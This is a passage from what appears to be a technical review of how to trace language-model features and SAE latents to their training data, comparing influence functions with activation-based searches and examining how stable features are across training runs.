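Let h(x) be the activations at some layer, and let the feature be a direction v, so its activation is vᵀh(x). Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of h(x) with respect to the parameters. The gradient of the feature's activation on a probe input p is J(p)ᵀv. The loss on a training example z depends on the same parameters through h, so its gradient is J(z)ᵀg(z), where g(z) is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's activations. Substituting both gradients into the influence formula gives the first row of the table below. In the last two rows, x is the prompt in a training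 example, y is the response the model is trained to give, and y′ is the response it would write on its own.

| Score | Formula | What the step drops |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the feature | −vᵀ J(p) H⁻¹ J(z)ᵀ g(z) | Nothing |
| Gradient similarity | −vᵀ J(p) J(z)ᵀ g(z) | Curvature |
| Alignment with the loss gradient | −vᵀ g(z) | The kernel J(p)J(z)ᵀ |
| Projection Difference | vᵀ [h(x, y) − h(x, y′)] | The loss gradient |
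| Vector Filter | vᵀ h(x, y) | The model's own response |

In the three-point example, replacing the Hessian H with 1 would multiply every influence by 11 and leave the ranking unchanged. With many parameters the ranking can change, because H⁻¹ shrinks some directions more than others. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), which applies influence functions to steering models, the H⁻¹ correction favors influence specific to the concept over directions that broadly disturb the model. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues used a simple image classifier whose Hessian they could compute accurately, and found that ranking examples by the effect of one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with ranking them using the inverse Hessian.

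The kernel J(p)J(z)ᵀ measures how much a parameter update made for the training example z affects the activations for the probe input p. Replacing it with the identity matrix assumes that an update that changes the activations for z changes the activations for p in the same way. Suppose the three-point example had a fourth point, D = (0, 5). The model predicts 0 for D whatever w is, so training on D can't change w, and its influence is zero. But the gradient with respect to the activation is 0 − 5 = −5, so without the kernel D would get the highest score.

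**The loss gradient.** Projection Difference comes from earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions associated with traits such as sycophancy. *Concept Influence* argues that training moves the activations away from those of the model's own response and toward those of the training response, so the difference between the two can stand in for −g(z). This is exact in the three-point example, because the loss is the squared error of the activation itself. The target minus the prediction is 0 for A, 1 for B and −1 for C. A language model's loss depends on the probabilities of the next tokens, so its gradient may not point along the difference between two sets of activations. *Concept Influence* calls the relation approximate, and this step is closer to an analogy than a derivation.

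**The model's own response.** Vector Filter would score A, B and C at 3, 1 and 1. These scores don't reflect that the model has nothing left to learn from A, or that B and C differ. Similarly, a training response can strongly activate a language model's flattery feature even though the model would have written something just as flattering. Training on that response would probably change the feature very little.

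Vector Filter lists the top-activating examples in the training set. Its ranking matches the influence ranking only if the parts of the influence calculation it drops don't change the order. But it scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for Projection Difference and 1,170 seconds for the full method, not counting the time to estimate the Hessian. For some fine-tuning datasets, the two faster methods also filter out harmful data about as well as the full method.

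Li and colleagues show that a similarity score exactly gives the effect of a gradient step that raises the model's output on an example, whatever the example's target is. In the three-point example, such a step would raise w in proportion to x, by 3 units for A and by 1 each for B and C, which are the activation scores. An activation ranking therefore predicts the effect of this step, but not the effect of a training step, which depends on the target.

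The difference between using gradients and comparing representations matters most when the target carries the important information. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on data in which 20 percent of the labels were wrong, then ranked the training images by how likely each was to be mislabeled. They scored the rankings on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order gets about 0.2. Ranking by similarity of the network's internal representations scored 0.216. Methods that used the loss gradient scored between 0.345 and 0.602, depending on the method and on what it measured.

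### Which parameters to differentiate

For a neuron, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and the training examples come from the model's corpus. An SAE latent depends on both the model's weights and the SAE's weights, which come from separate training runs.

To trace a latent to the language model's training corpus, we keep the SAE fixed and differentiate through it with respect to the model's weights θ. The latent's activation is σ(wᵀh(x; θ) + b), where w is its row of the encoder matrix, so a small change in θ changes the activation by changing h. L is the language model's training loss, and the candidates are the documents in that corpus. The vector v in the chain above is the encoder row w, not the decoder column that often represents the latent's direction.

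To trace the latent to the SAE's corpus, one keeps the language model fixed and differentiates with respect to the SAE's weights, φ. The loss is then the SAE's own, L_SAE, and the influence of a token t in the SAE's corpus is

I_SAE(t) = −∇_φ a(φ)ᵀ H_SAE⁻¹ ∇_φ L_SAE(t),

where H_SAE is the Hessian of the total SAE loss. The researchers behind *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), for example, trained some of their SAEs on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, a public text collection. This formula would trace those latents to passages in OpenWebText, whether or not the language model had ever trained on them.

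Confusing the two calculations gives a meaningless answer. If an SAE latent comes from an untrained network, as in Heap and colleagues' experiments, only the SAE's corpus can contain data that shaped the latent. Changing that corpus can't keep a concept out of the language model, because it leaves the model unchanged and can at most remove the concept's entry from the SAE's dictionary.

Removing a document from the model's corpus changes the model, and therefore what a new SAE trained on that model's activations would learn. Neither calculation covers this effect. With the SAE fixed, the score estimates only how the existing latent's activation would change.

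Researchers also restrict which of the model's own weights they differentiate, usually to save memory:

- Grosse and colleagues use only the MLP layers (the blocks that process each token separately), and say that this probably misses influence that passes through other parameters.
- *Concept Influence* uses only the attention layers by default, after finding that they gave similar performance with much less memory.
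- Chen and colleagues use only the weights that belong to the component they study, such as a single attention head, in both the gradients and the Hessian.

Chen and colleagues' choice is natural for finding which data trained a particular head, but it leaves out the data that trained the other parts of the model that the head depends on. For instance, an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer that passes information from each token to the next. Training examples that improve the earlier head can also improve the induction head, but this effect would not be counted.

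Weights after the feature's layer can't affect its activation on a given input, so their part of ∇a is zero. The exact inverse Hessian could still give them some influence, because a change in later layers changes which earlier weights are best. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so it removes this effect.

### What the score estimates

The derivation assumed that training had reached a unique minimum. Language models have many equally good parameter settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, says that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice.

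Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, broke the gap between influence estimates and retraining without an example into five parts:

- **Starting point.** Retraining starts from random or early weights, while an influence function describes a change that starts from the trained weights. In a network with many minima, the two can end in different places.
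- **Damping.** The term λI acts as a penalty for moving far from the trained weights.
- **Unfinished training.** If training stopped early, continuing it without z changes the parameters mostly because of the extra training and only slightly because z is missing.
- **Linearization.** The formula extends a straight line from the effect of a tiny change in weight.
- **Solver error.** Programs compute the product with the inverse Hessian only approximately.

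In their experiments with neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues argue that these three reflect a different question rather than errors. They define the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which influence functions estimate much better. The PBRF is the solution to a modified training problem that starts from the trained model, changes the weight of z, and finds the parameters that best respond to this change while keeping both the parameters and the predictions on the training data close to their original values. When ε = 0, the trained model is the exact solution, even if training stopped early.

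To test this, they trained five image classifiers on a tenth of the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, removed 20 random training images one at a time, and measured the change in test loss. The table shows how strongly the influence estimates correlate with each of three reference measurements.

| Network | Retraining from the original starting weights | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
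|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The low correlations with retraining are partly due to noise in the retraining results. Removing one random image out of thousands has a tiny effect, which chance differences between training runs can obscure. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that this randomness causes much of the mismatch. The table is therefore good evidence that influence functions estimate the PBRF, but weaker evidence about how well they would predict the average effect of removing an example over many training runs.

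*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, adopts this reading. It interprets a sentence's influence as the trained model's response to giving that sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it. Influence scores also apply only to the model weights at which they were computed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) does not compare scores from different checkpoints (saved versions of a model), because each set describes a small change to a different starting model.

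Grosse and colleagues tested EK-FAC only against the PBRF, and they left open how well the PBRF captures the parts of training that people want to understand. They expected influence functions to miss the formation of complex circuits. This is a serious limitation for studying where features come from, because a circuit's formation is often what one wants to explain.

### Accuracy in language models

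A common test of accuracy retrains a model on many random subsets of the data. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses 100 subsets, each with half of the training text. The test adds up the influence scores of the examples in each subset, then checks how well these sums rank the retrained models' actual losses. Averaging over many examples avoids measuring one tiny effect at a time, but it also gives methods credit for predicting effects that just add up. The paper also retrains models after removing the top-scoring text, starting from GPT-2's pretrained weights. These runs test attribution for fine-tuning, when many features already exist.

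Sindlinger and colleagues studied pretraining instead. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them without any sentence that their filters matched to a particular grammatical pattern, such as reflexives ("the boy hurt himself"). They kept the test items that only the model trained on the full data got right. The removed sentences as a group had clearly mattered for these items, so a good attribution method should rank some of those sentences highly.

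Results varied a lot between patterns. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For reflexives, the figure was at most 30 percent in the largest model, while a simple keyword search reached 100 percent. Results were also poor for facts, where at most 35 percent of the top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. K-FAC was the most consistent of three methods, and gradient similarity without curvature was the weakest. Each model had a single training run, so some of the variation could be chance.

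However, a sentence without the pattern is not necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive but could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Sindlinger and colleagues report that *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested this idea on 15 grammatical phenomena. Its filters left some sentences unmatched, and removing the most influential of these lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Influence functions can find useful examples that a search for the obvious pattern would miss. Similarly, a document that influences a feature may not activate it at all.

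Other sentences probably rank high because of the method. For facts, 22 percent of the top ten sentences in the Wikipedia model were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to scaling every gradient to the same length, which stops examples with large gradients from dominating but gives a single name in a short fragment more weight. A scaled score also no longer estimates the size of Δ(z), only a direction of agreement.

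The choice of what to measure can matter as much as the quality of the Hessian approximation. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on science questions with answers and written explanations. Some training examples had wrong answers, and others had explanations that didn't match the question. Attribution methods found the wrong answers fairly well (scoring 0.64 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect) when the measured quantity was the model's score for the answer token or its lead over the next-best answer. The same methods scored only 0.11 to 0.13 when it was the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss worked better for finding mismatched explanations, where a simple gradient method scored 0.596 with it and 0.242 with the lead over the next-best answer.

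This supports measuring a feature's activation directly if the question is about the feature. A test loss combines everything that affects the model's output, most of which may be unrelated to the feature. But these accuracy studies measured outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about activations. The most relevant test is to retrain with the identified examples removed or repeated and check whether the component changes, as Chen and colleagues did for attention heads.

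### From a small reweighting to the formation of a feature

Even a perfect estimate of the PBRF would differ from an account of how the feature formed.

Influence functions are computed at the end of training, so they miss its history. In the three-point example, A has zero influence at the final value, w = 1. But if training had started from w = 0, A would have pushed w upward with a force of 9 at the first step, B with a force of 2 and C not at all, so nine elevenths of the initial push would have come from A. By the end, the model predicts A perfectly, so A's gradient is zero. Similarly, a document that taught a language model some concept early on could have almost no influence later, because the model has already learned all it can from that document. Computing influence at several checkpoints recovers some of this history.

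The score also measures a feature's strength, which is weak evidence of whether the feature would exist without particular training examples. If the training data contains a thousand near-identical pages about a bridge, each page could score near zero even if the bridge feature would never have formed without the whole group.

Nonzero scores can also be misleading. Even in an untrained network, the damped formula would generally give some examples positive influence on a latent. Training on those examples would strengthen the latent, but they can't have caused it. A positive score is evidence about a feature's origin only if we also have evidence that training produced the feature.

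Gradients also fail to trace SAE latents that are inactive on the probe inputs. Below the threshold, a latent's activation is zero, and a small change in the weights leaves it at zero. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is every influence score, even for training data that would soon activate the latent. A researcher can avoid this by measuring the latent's value before the threshold.

Adding up the scores of individual examples can't capture their combined effect, as removing A and B showed. Bae and colleagues found that the linearization error rose sharply as they removed more of the data, and that the gap due to the starting point also grew. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) extends the method to groups by accounting for interactions between examples. That should help when two documents partly replace or reinforce each other, but the method still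 describes only changes around the trained model.

A document can affect a feature indirectly, through other features. Text about rivers might help a model form a general feature for rivers, which later makes it easier to learn a feature for bridges. If the influence formula covers all the model's weights, it includes how giving the river text more weight in the training loss would now change the bridge feature's activation. It doesn't include how learning about rivers earlier changed what the model could learn from the documents that followed. That effect could be large even if the final model no longer needs the river text to keep either feature.

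Finally, the ranking of training examples depends on the probe inputs. With x = −1 as the probe in the three-point example, the activation is −w, and B and C swap signs. In a large model, different probes can produce entirely different rankings. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet activates on both text and photographs, and the training data that would strengthen its response to the name might have little effect on its response to the pictures.

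Top-activating examples are a natural choice of probe because the latent is active on them. They help define the effect whose causes the researcher is looking for, but they need not be among those causes. Any bias in the search corpus carries over to the probes. For example, probes for BERT's neuron 221 would be questions about songs if they came from Quora. A researcher who used only these could accurately estimate what strengthens the neuron's response to songs, but mistake this for an explanation of the whole neuron's origin.

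## Comparing the two lists for the same feature

If the documents that most influence a feature were also the ones that activate it most, an activation search would find them without the need for gradients. Few researchers have checked this by making both lists for the same feature. In the existing comparisons, the lists overlap a good deal, but some of the overlap comes from components that the two calculations share.

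### Twenty latents in Gemma 2 2B

The most direct comparison is a small experiment that a researcher ran in December 2025, in about 20 hours, for an application to a research program. The researcher used 20 latents from a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, and 10,000 documents from the Pile. For each latent, the researcher made one list of the 200 documents with the highest activation and another of the 200 with the highest influence scores, which estimate how training the SAE on a document would change the latent's activation if the language model were held fixed.

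The researcher measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The mean over the 20 latents was 0.468 ± 0.190. Two lists of 200 that share s documents have an index of s/(400 − s), so 0.468 corresponds to about 128 shared documents. If the ± is a standard deviation, an index one standard deviation below the mean corresponds to about 87 shared documents, and an index one standard deviation above it corresponds to about 159.

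Two random lists would share about 4 documents, since each document on one list has a 1 in 50 chance of being on the other. That gives an index of 4/396, or about 0.01. The researcher's write-up gives the chance level as 0.02, which is the fraction of one list that would appear on the other. The observed overlap is far above both figures.

One latent in the project responds to the word "short", and its most influential documents included Wikipedia articles about short films and short stories. For some other latents, the influential documents were rarely the top-activating ones.

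### How much agreement the calculation builds in

Random lists from all 10,000 documents are the wrong comparison, because most of those documents could hardly score at all. To see why, write h for the language model's activations at a token, w for the latent's row of the encoder, d for its decoder direction, and e for the SAE's reconstruction error, h − ĥ. As Lieberum and colleagues set it out, the SAE's training loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the number of active latents. Where the latent is active, the gradient of this loss with respect to w is −2(e·d)h. Where it is inactive, the gradient is zero. The gradient of the latent's activation at a probe token is just h_p, the model's activations there. Leaving out curvature, the token's influence is then

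2(e·d)(h_p·h) if the latent is active on the token, and 0 otherwise.

A document that never activates the latent therefore has no influence on it, except what the curvature term passes on from other latents. Both lists therefore draw mainly on documents that activate it. If there are 300 of these, two random lists of 200 drawn from them would share about 133 documents, for an index of 0.5, slightly more than the experiment found. The write-up doesn't report how many documents activated each latent, so we can't tell how much of the overlap comes from drawing both lists from the same limited set.

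This part of the overlap isn't an error, because text that leaves a latent inactive gives its encoder weights no direct gradient at that point in training.

Among the documents that activate the latent, the two rankings can still differ because of the factor e·d, which is positive when the latent should have been more active and negative when it should have been less active. A document that the SAE already reconstructs perfectly has no influence, however strongly it activates the latent.

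The choice of probes makes such differences less likely. The researcher measured each latent's maximum activation on its top-activating examples, and the factor h_p·h tends to be larger for text that resembles these probes, which pulls the influence list toward the top-activating list. The probes also seem to have come from the same 10,000 documents, so a probe could get a high score because it was compared with itself. The write-up calls this leakage one of the biggest limitations of the method.

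The loss may have built in more agreement. In a logbook entry about the "short" latent, the researcher describes using summed squared activations as a stand-in for the training loss. With that loss, the gradient with respect to w is 2ah, where a is the latent's activation, and the influence becomes

−2a(h_p·h).

This score uses the activation in place of the error term. Apart from its sign, the score is the activation multiplied by the similarity to a top-activating example, so a ranking by its size would resemble the activation ranking no matter what data the SAE had learned from. It's unclear whether the comparison of 20 latents also used the stand-in, because the write-up refers there only to a document's "loss".

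The meaning of the scores' sign is also uncertain. In this comparison, the write-up takes positive scores to mark documents that strengthen the latent. For a later experiment with the same software, it says that positive scores mark documents that lower the measured quantity. If that convention also applied here, the 200 "most influential" documents were the ones that would weaken the latent.

Finally, the pool was small, and the researcher expected less overlap in a larger one. With a million documents, the hypothetical latent above would be active in about 30,000, and two random lists of 200 from those would share one or two documents instead of 133. A large overlap there would be much better evidence that the most influential documents also tend to be the ones that activate the latent most strongly.

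### Documents from outside the training set

The write-up describes the 10,000 documents as training documents for the SAE, but many of them probably weren't. Lieberum and colleagues say in a footnote that they didn't train the SAEs on the Pile. Some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, may well be in both datasets, but the experiment included no check for this.

A document outside the training set can't have helped form the latent, so its influence score can only estimate how adding the document would change the latent.

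Text could even score highly because the SAE never learned from it. A token's influence grows with its reconstruction error, which may be large on text unlike the training data. When Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions worsened most on Europarl, a multilingual part of the Pile. They suspect this is because the SAE was trained mostly on English text. A French document could therefore rank high on an influence list for a latent learned almost entirely from English text.

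### A measurement without probe inputs

The same researcher also looked for documents that affect latent "splitting", where one latent in a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one. The researcher measured the cosine similarity between the decoder directions of pairs of latents, which is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. This depends only on the SAE's weights, so it doesn't need top-activating examples or any other probes. The training loss was the SAE's reconstruction error.

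The experiment covered 50 pairs of features. Half were the most similar pairs in the SAE, judged by decoder directions and how often they were active together, and half were random. For each pair, the researcher scored 1,000 Pile documents and kept the 100 that would push the two directions together most and the 100 that would push them apart most.

The researcher's coactivation score gave no evidence that the latents are active on the same tokens in documents that push them together and on different tokens in documents that push them apart. The write-up's summary still reports this pattern, based on a few case studies. In one of these, a latent for statistical analysis and a latent for mathematical expressions were active on the same double hyphens in the document that pushed them together most. But two latents for numbers and dates were active on the first and second digits of the day in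 both kinds of document.

The formula suggests why the prediction failed. The gradient of the squared error with respect to a decoder direction dᵢ is −2aᵢe, so training moves dᵢ toward the error e in proportion to the latent's activation aᵢ. Ignoring the correction that keeps each direction at length 1, a training step of size η changes the similarity of two directions by

2η[aᵢ(e·dⱼ) + aⱼ(e·dᵢ)].

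If both latents are active and the SAE has made both too weak, the two products are positive and the directions move together. If it has made both too strong, the directions move apart. The error determines which way they move, and coactivation affects how far. The formula also fits the results for random pairs, where the researcher saw no clear patterns and the selected documents often barely activated either latent. When both activations are near zero, every document has almost no effect, so the ranking may be mostly noise. The scores therefore depend heavily on activations even when they are calculated without probes.

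### Correlations between attribution scores

*Concept Influence* compares four scores on four larger fine-tuning datasets used in research on emergent misalignment. It uses a concept direction for a trait such as "evil" instead of an SAE latent. Two of the scores are the activation-based approximations, Vector Filter and Projection Difference. The third is the full influence on the direction's activation, and the fourth comes from ordinary influence functions, which measure the effect on the loss for chosen responses.

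| Score | Uses the concept direction | Uses gradients and curvature | Uses probe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Filter | Yes | No | No |
| Projection Difference | Yes | No | No |
| Influence on the direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary influence function | No | Yes | Yes |

In nearly every case, the three scores that use the direction correlated more strongly with one another than the two activation-based scores did with ordinary influence functions. The two gradient-based scores correlated with each other at 0.37 to 0.45, except on the medical advice data. At a correlation of 0.4, a linear prediction from one score explains only 16 percent of the variance in the other.

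As a shortcut, the researchers also computed influence using gradients from only some of the model's layers. The correlation with the full result was usually above 0.9, but fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 for two datasets when they skipped the most layers. Changing what the calculation measures therefore seems to affect the scores more than leaving out much of the network.

The correlations alone don't establish *Concept Influence*'s conclusion that activation-based and Hessian-based methods measure fundamentally different notions of influence. Scores that share more components tend to agree more, and the influence on the direction shares some with both groups. The activation-based scores also come from the model before fine-tuning, while the probe responses for the gradient-based scores come from the fine-tuned model. *Concept Influence* calls for a more systematic comparison of the two models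 to separate the effects of representation geometry from those of training.

The datasets could also produce a moderate correlation by themselves, because half of each is harmful and half is harmless. If two scores each rated the harmful half about 1.6 standard deviations higher but were otherwise unrelated, their overall correlation would be 0.4, even though neither score would help predict the other within the harmful half. Correlations within each half would show whether the methods agree about which harmful examples matter most.

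The researchers also grouped the training examples by which SAE latents they activate and added up each group's influence on one response, in which a fine-tuned model encouraged violent revenge. The groups with the most ordinary influence had labels such as "legal terms" and "tax relief", which matched incidental details of the response. The groups with the most influence on the "evil" direction concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Ordinary influence measures a change in loss and the other score measures a change in activation, so it means little that the top score was nearly 2,000 times higher for the "evil" direction.

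### Ranking latents by influence

Another way to compare activation with influence is to rank latents instead of documents. Yu, Ghosal and Gan, in *Correcting Influence*, fine-tuned two small language models on multiple-choice questions and inserted an SAE into a middle layer of each. For each test question, they estimated how much each latent contributed to each training example's influence on the model's answer. They ranked the latents by their average contribution across training examples, then compared this ranking with rankings by activation strength and by how often each latent is active.

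To test the rankings, Yu and colleagues set the top latents to zero. Removing 50 to 100 latents from the influence ranking sharply lowered the model's score for the correct answer, and removing the same number from either activation-based ranking lowered it less. When they kept only the top latents, the influence ranking preserved more of the model's answers. The results differed even though both kinds of ranking again use the latent's activation, which is one factor in the influence score.

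This is good evidence that the most active latents are not always the ones that matter most for an answer. It is weaker evidence about training data, because setting a latent to zero changes only the finished model's computation. Yu and colleagues did not test removing the corresponding training signal during fine-tuning, and they leave that experiment to future work.

### Two latents in Pythia-70M

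Chen and colleagues applied their attribution method to two SAE latents in Pythia-70M and printed a few of the highest-ranked training samples for each. The samples for latent 9500 contain mathematical notation in LaTeX. Those for latent 31939 are full of line breaks and include a list of arithmetic exercises and part of a book's index.

The samples look right, but Chen and colleagues print no top-activating examples beside them and do not report how much the two lists overlap. They call the samples a preliminary "qualitative sanity check". They also write that influence scores alone do not imply causality, so they retrained models to test their results for attention heads, but they did not do this for the two latents.

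Their method for SAE latents makes the two lists likely to look alike. It restricts the calculation to the latent's encoder and decoder weights, and the gradients for both are zero wherever the latent is inactive. High-scoring samples for a LaTeX latent will therefore nearly always contain text that activates it, and most of that text will be LaTeX. The method is also better suited to finding the text that shaped the SAE latent than the text that led Pythia to learn the underlying direction.

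### What overlap and disagreement can show

A large overlap supports the claim that, for this feature, corpus and measurement, an activation search finds many of the same documents as an influence calculation while using less compute. The overlap doesn't show that either list contains causes, because the top page in both lists could have so many near-copies that removing it would change nothing.

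Disagreement between the lists is harder to interpret. A document that appears only on the influence list might have helped the feature form, or it might rank high because of a poor curvature estimate. If a document appears only on the top-activating list, it might never have affected the feature, or it might have done so only early in training.

Several checks could narrow this down without retraining:

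- Split the probes in half and make an influence list from each half. If those two lists share only 130 of 200 documents, an overlap of 128 with the top-activating list is about as high as one could expect.
- Draw the random lists only from documents that activate the feature.
- Compare the influence list with the top-activating list of an unrelated feature. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on attention heads. They took the 100,000 samples with the highest scores for one induction head and scored them for every other head. Most heads that were not induction heads got scores about ten times lower.
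- Repeat the comparison on an SAE for an untrained network. Any overlap there can't be evidence about what the language model learned from its data.

These checks can show that an overlap is larger than the shared ingredients would produce, but they can't show that the documents had an effect. The most useful documents for testing that are the ones on only one list. A typical latent in the Gemma experiment had about 72 of these on each list. If training without the influence-only documents weakened a feature, and training without the same number of activation-only documents did not, the gradient-based list would include documents that contributed to the feature but were absent from the activation list.

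## Repeated training runs: is it the same feature?

To test whether some documents helped a feature form, researchers have to train a model without those documents and be able to recognize the feature if it forms again. But a feature often has no clear counterpart even when researchers retrain on exactly the same data, so failing to find it after removing some documents is weak evidence that those documents caused it.

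### Finding a counterpart

Suppose two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights. The model's outputs stay the same, but neuron 12 now does what neuron 407 did. A neuron's number therefore doesn't identify it across training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that SAE latents have no inherent order either.

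Researchers usually match latents by direction. For each latent in one SAE, they find the latent in the other with the most similar decoder direction, and count the two as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, meaning the directions are within about 46 degrees of each other. That threshold is far above chance, since the closest of 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activation space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They pair the latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and count a latent as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

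This works for two SAEs that reconstruct the same model's activations, but two models with different starting weights could represent the same concept in unrelated directions.

### How often features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. Every run used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the SAE's random starting weights differed. Two runs shared 42 percent of their latents. Across nine runs, about 35 percent of a run's latents appeared in no other run.

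Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.865. The second SAE was trained on the same language model but had no close counterpart to this latent. The nearest one responded to characters inside longer words.

Smaller dictionaries are more consistent. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained a 15-latent SAE five times, and on average 93.3 percent of the latents matched. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* found the same trend in GPT-2.

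Neurons recur much less often when researchers retrain the whole language model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models with different starting weights. They matched neurons by how strongly their activations correlated over 100 million tokens, and found that only 1 to 5 percent consistently had a counterpart. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, got 5.7 percent with a similar method, 11.3 percent with a looser threshold and 2.4 percent with a stricter one.

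| What the researchers trained again | Size of dictionary | Share with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| SAE for ORZ-7B (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*) | 15 | 93% |
| SAE for GPT-2 (*SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*) | 3,072 | 71–83% |
| SAE for GPT-2 (same source) | 12,288 | 55–56% |
| SAE for Pythia-160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% |
| SAE for Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,000 | 30% |
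| GPT-2 itself, comparing neurons (Nandan and colleagues) | No SAE | 6% |

The matching rules differ, so only the broad trend is meaningful. Even if removing a document had no effect on Pythia-160M, a new SAE would still lack a counterpart for about 58 percent of the old latents, which is a serious problem for causal claims.

### How much of the instability comes from the method

In all the SAE comparisons above, the language model stayed fixed, so the differences came from training the SAE. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan trace some of these differences to the enormous activations that language models produce on a few tokens, often including the first. These can make activations vary far more along one direction, the first principal component, than along all others combined. In the middle of GPT-2, this component accounts for 97 percent of the variance.

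An SAE can reconstruct this component in many ways. Suppose it is 6 units long and lies along the x-axis. A single latent pointing along the axis can reconstruct it with an activation of 6. So can two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and activations of 5 each, because their sideways parts cancel. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the sideways parts can point almost anywhere and may differ between runs. If they are perpendicular in two runs, a latent from one run has a similarity of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 with a latent from the other, so the two don't match.

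Setting one of these latents to zero spoils the cancellation and does a lot of damage, so they often rank as the most important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Delisle and Tan then removed the component before training the SAE and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 with a match rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. Penalizing large activations also raised the share, from 6.4 to 94.9 percent in GPT-2, probably because the two-latent solution requires a total activation of 10 instead of 6.

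So this one component explains most of the instability among the most important latents, but little of it among the rest. The latents that jointly reconstruct it make up only about 1 percent of a dictionary. Even after the repair, only 44 to 68 percent of all latents had a match.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different starting weights. About 52 percent of latents had a match in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent had a match in at most 5 percent of them. These unstable latents affected the model's predictions much less than the stable ones and responded more often to surface patterns such as parts of words. More training reduced the unstable share, but about 8 percent of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. An older SAE design that penalizes large activations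 had fewer than 1 percent unstable latents but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

The unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned a similar space in every run. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 crowded into one plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the crowded 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can reconstruct activations in the plane about equally well, so each run can learn a different set. Unstable latents in SAEs trained on real model activations may have other causes too.

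### When data determine the dictionary

An SAE is identifiable if, given enough data, every training run would produce the same latents, apart from their order and other trivial differences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls identifiability a "stubborn issue".

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an SAE trained on a fraction of the data will approach the same features as one trained on all of it under four conditions. Both runs must have the same objective, the samples must be large enough to represent it, training must find the best solution, and all the best solutions must contain the same features. More data can't guarantee the last condition, but it increased the overlap in practice. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched those in a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens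 rose from 2.2 percent with 5 million tokens to 28.9 percent with 50 million.

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still produce different latent activations for the same input. If four directions satisfy a + b = c + d, one encoder could represent that sum with the first two latents and another with the last two. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this ambiguity can occur even with a perfectly stable dictionary. They also give conditions under which it nearly disappears: the SAE reconstructs activations accurately, the data cover the activation space densely, concepts that occur together have sufficiently distinct directions, and concepts occur in varied enough combinations. The SAEs they designed with these conditions in mind were more stable than standard ones.

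A latent that recurs across runs is more likely to reflect something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, even though the latents could still get high label scores. But recurrence doesn't prove the model uses the feature. The "red square" latent from Apollo's example would probably recur in every run, because SAE training rewards it.

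### Missing from the dictionary or from the model

A latent can be absent because the SAE never learned it. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of them in their largest SAE.

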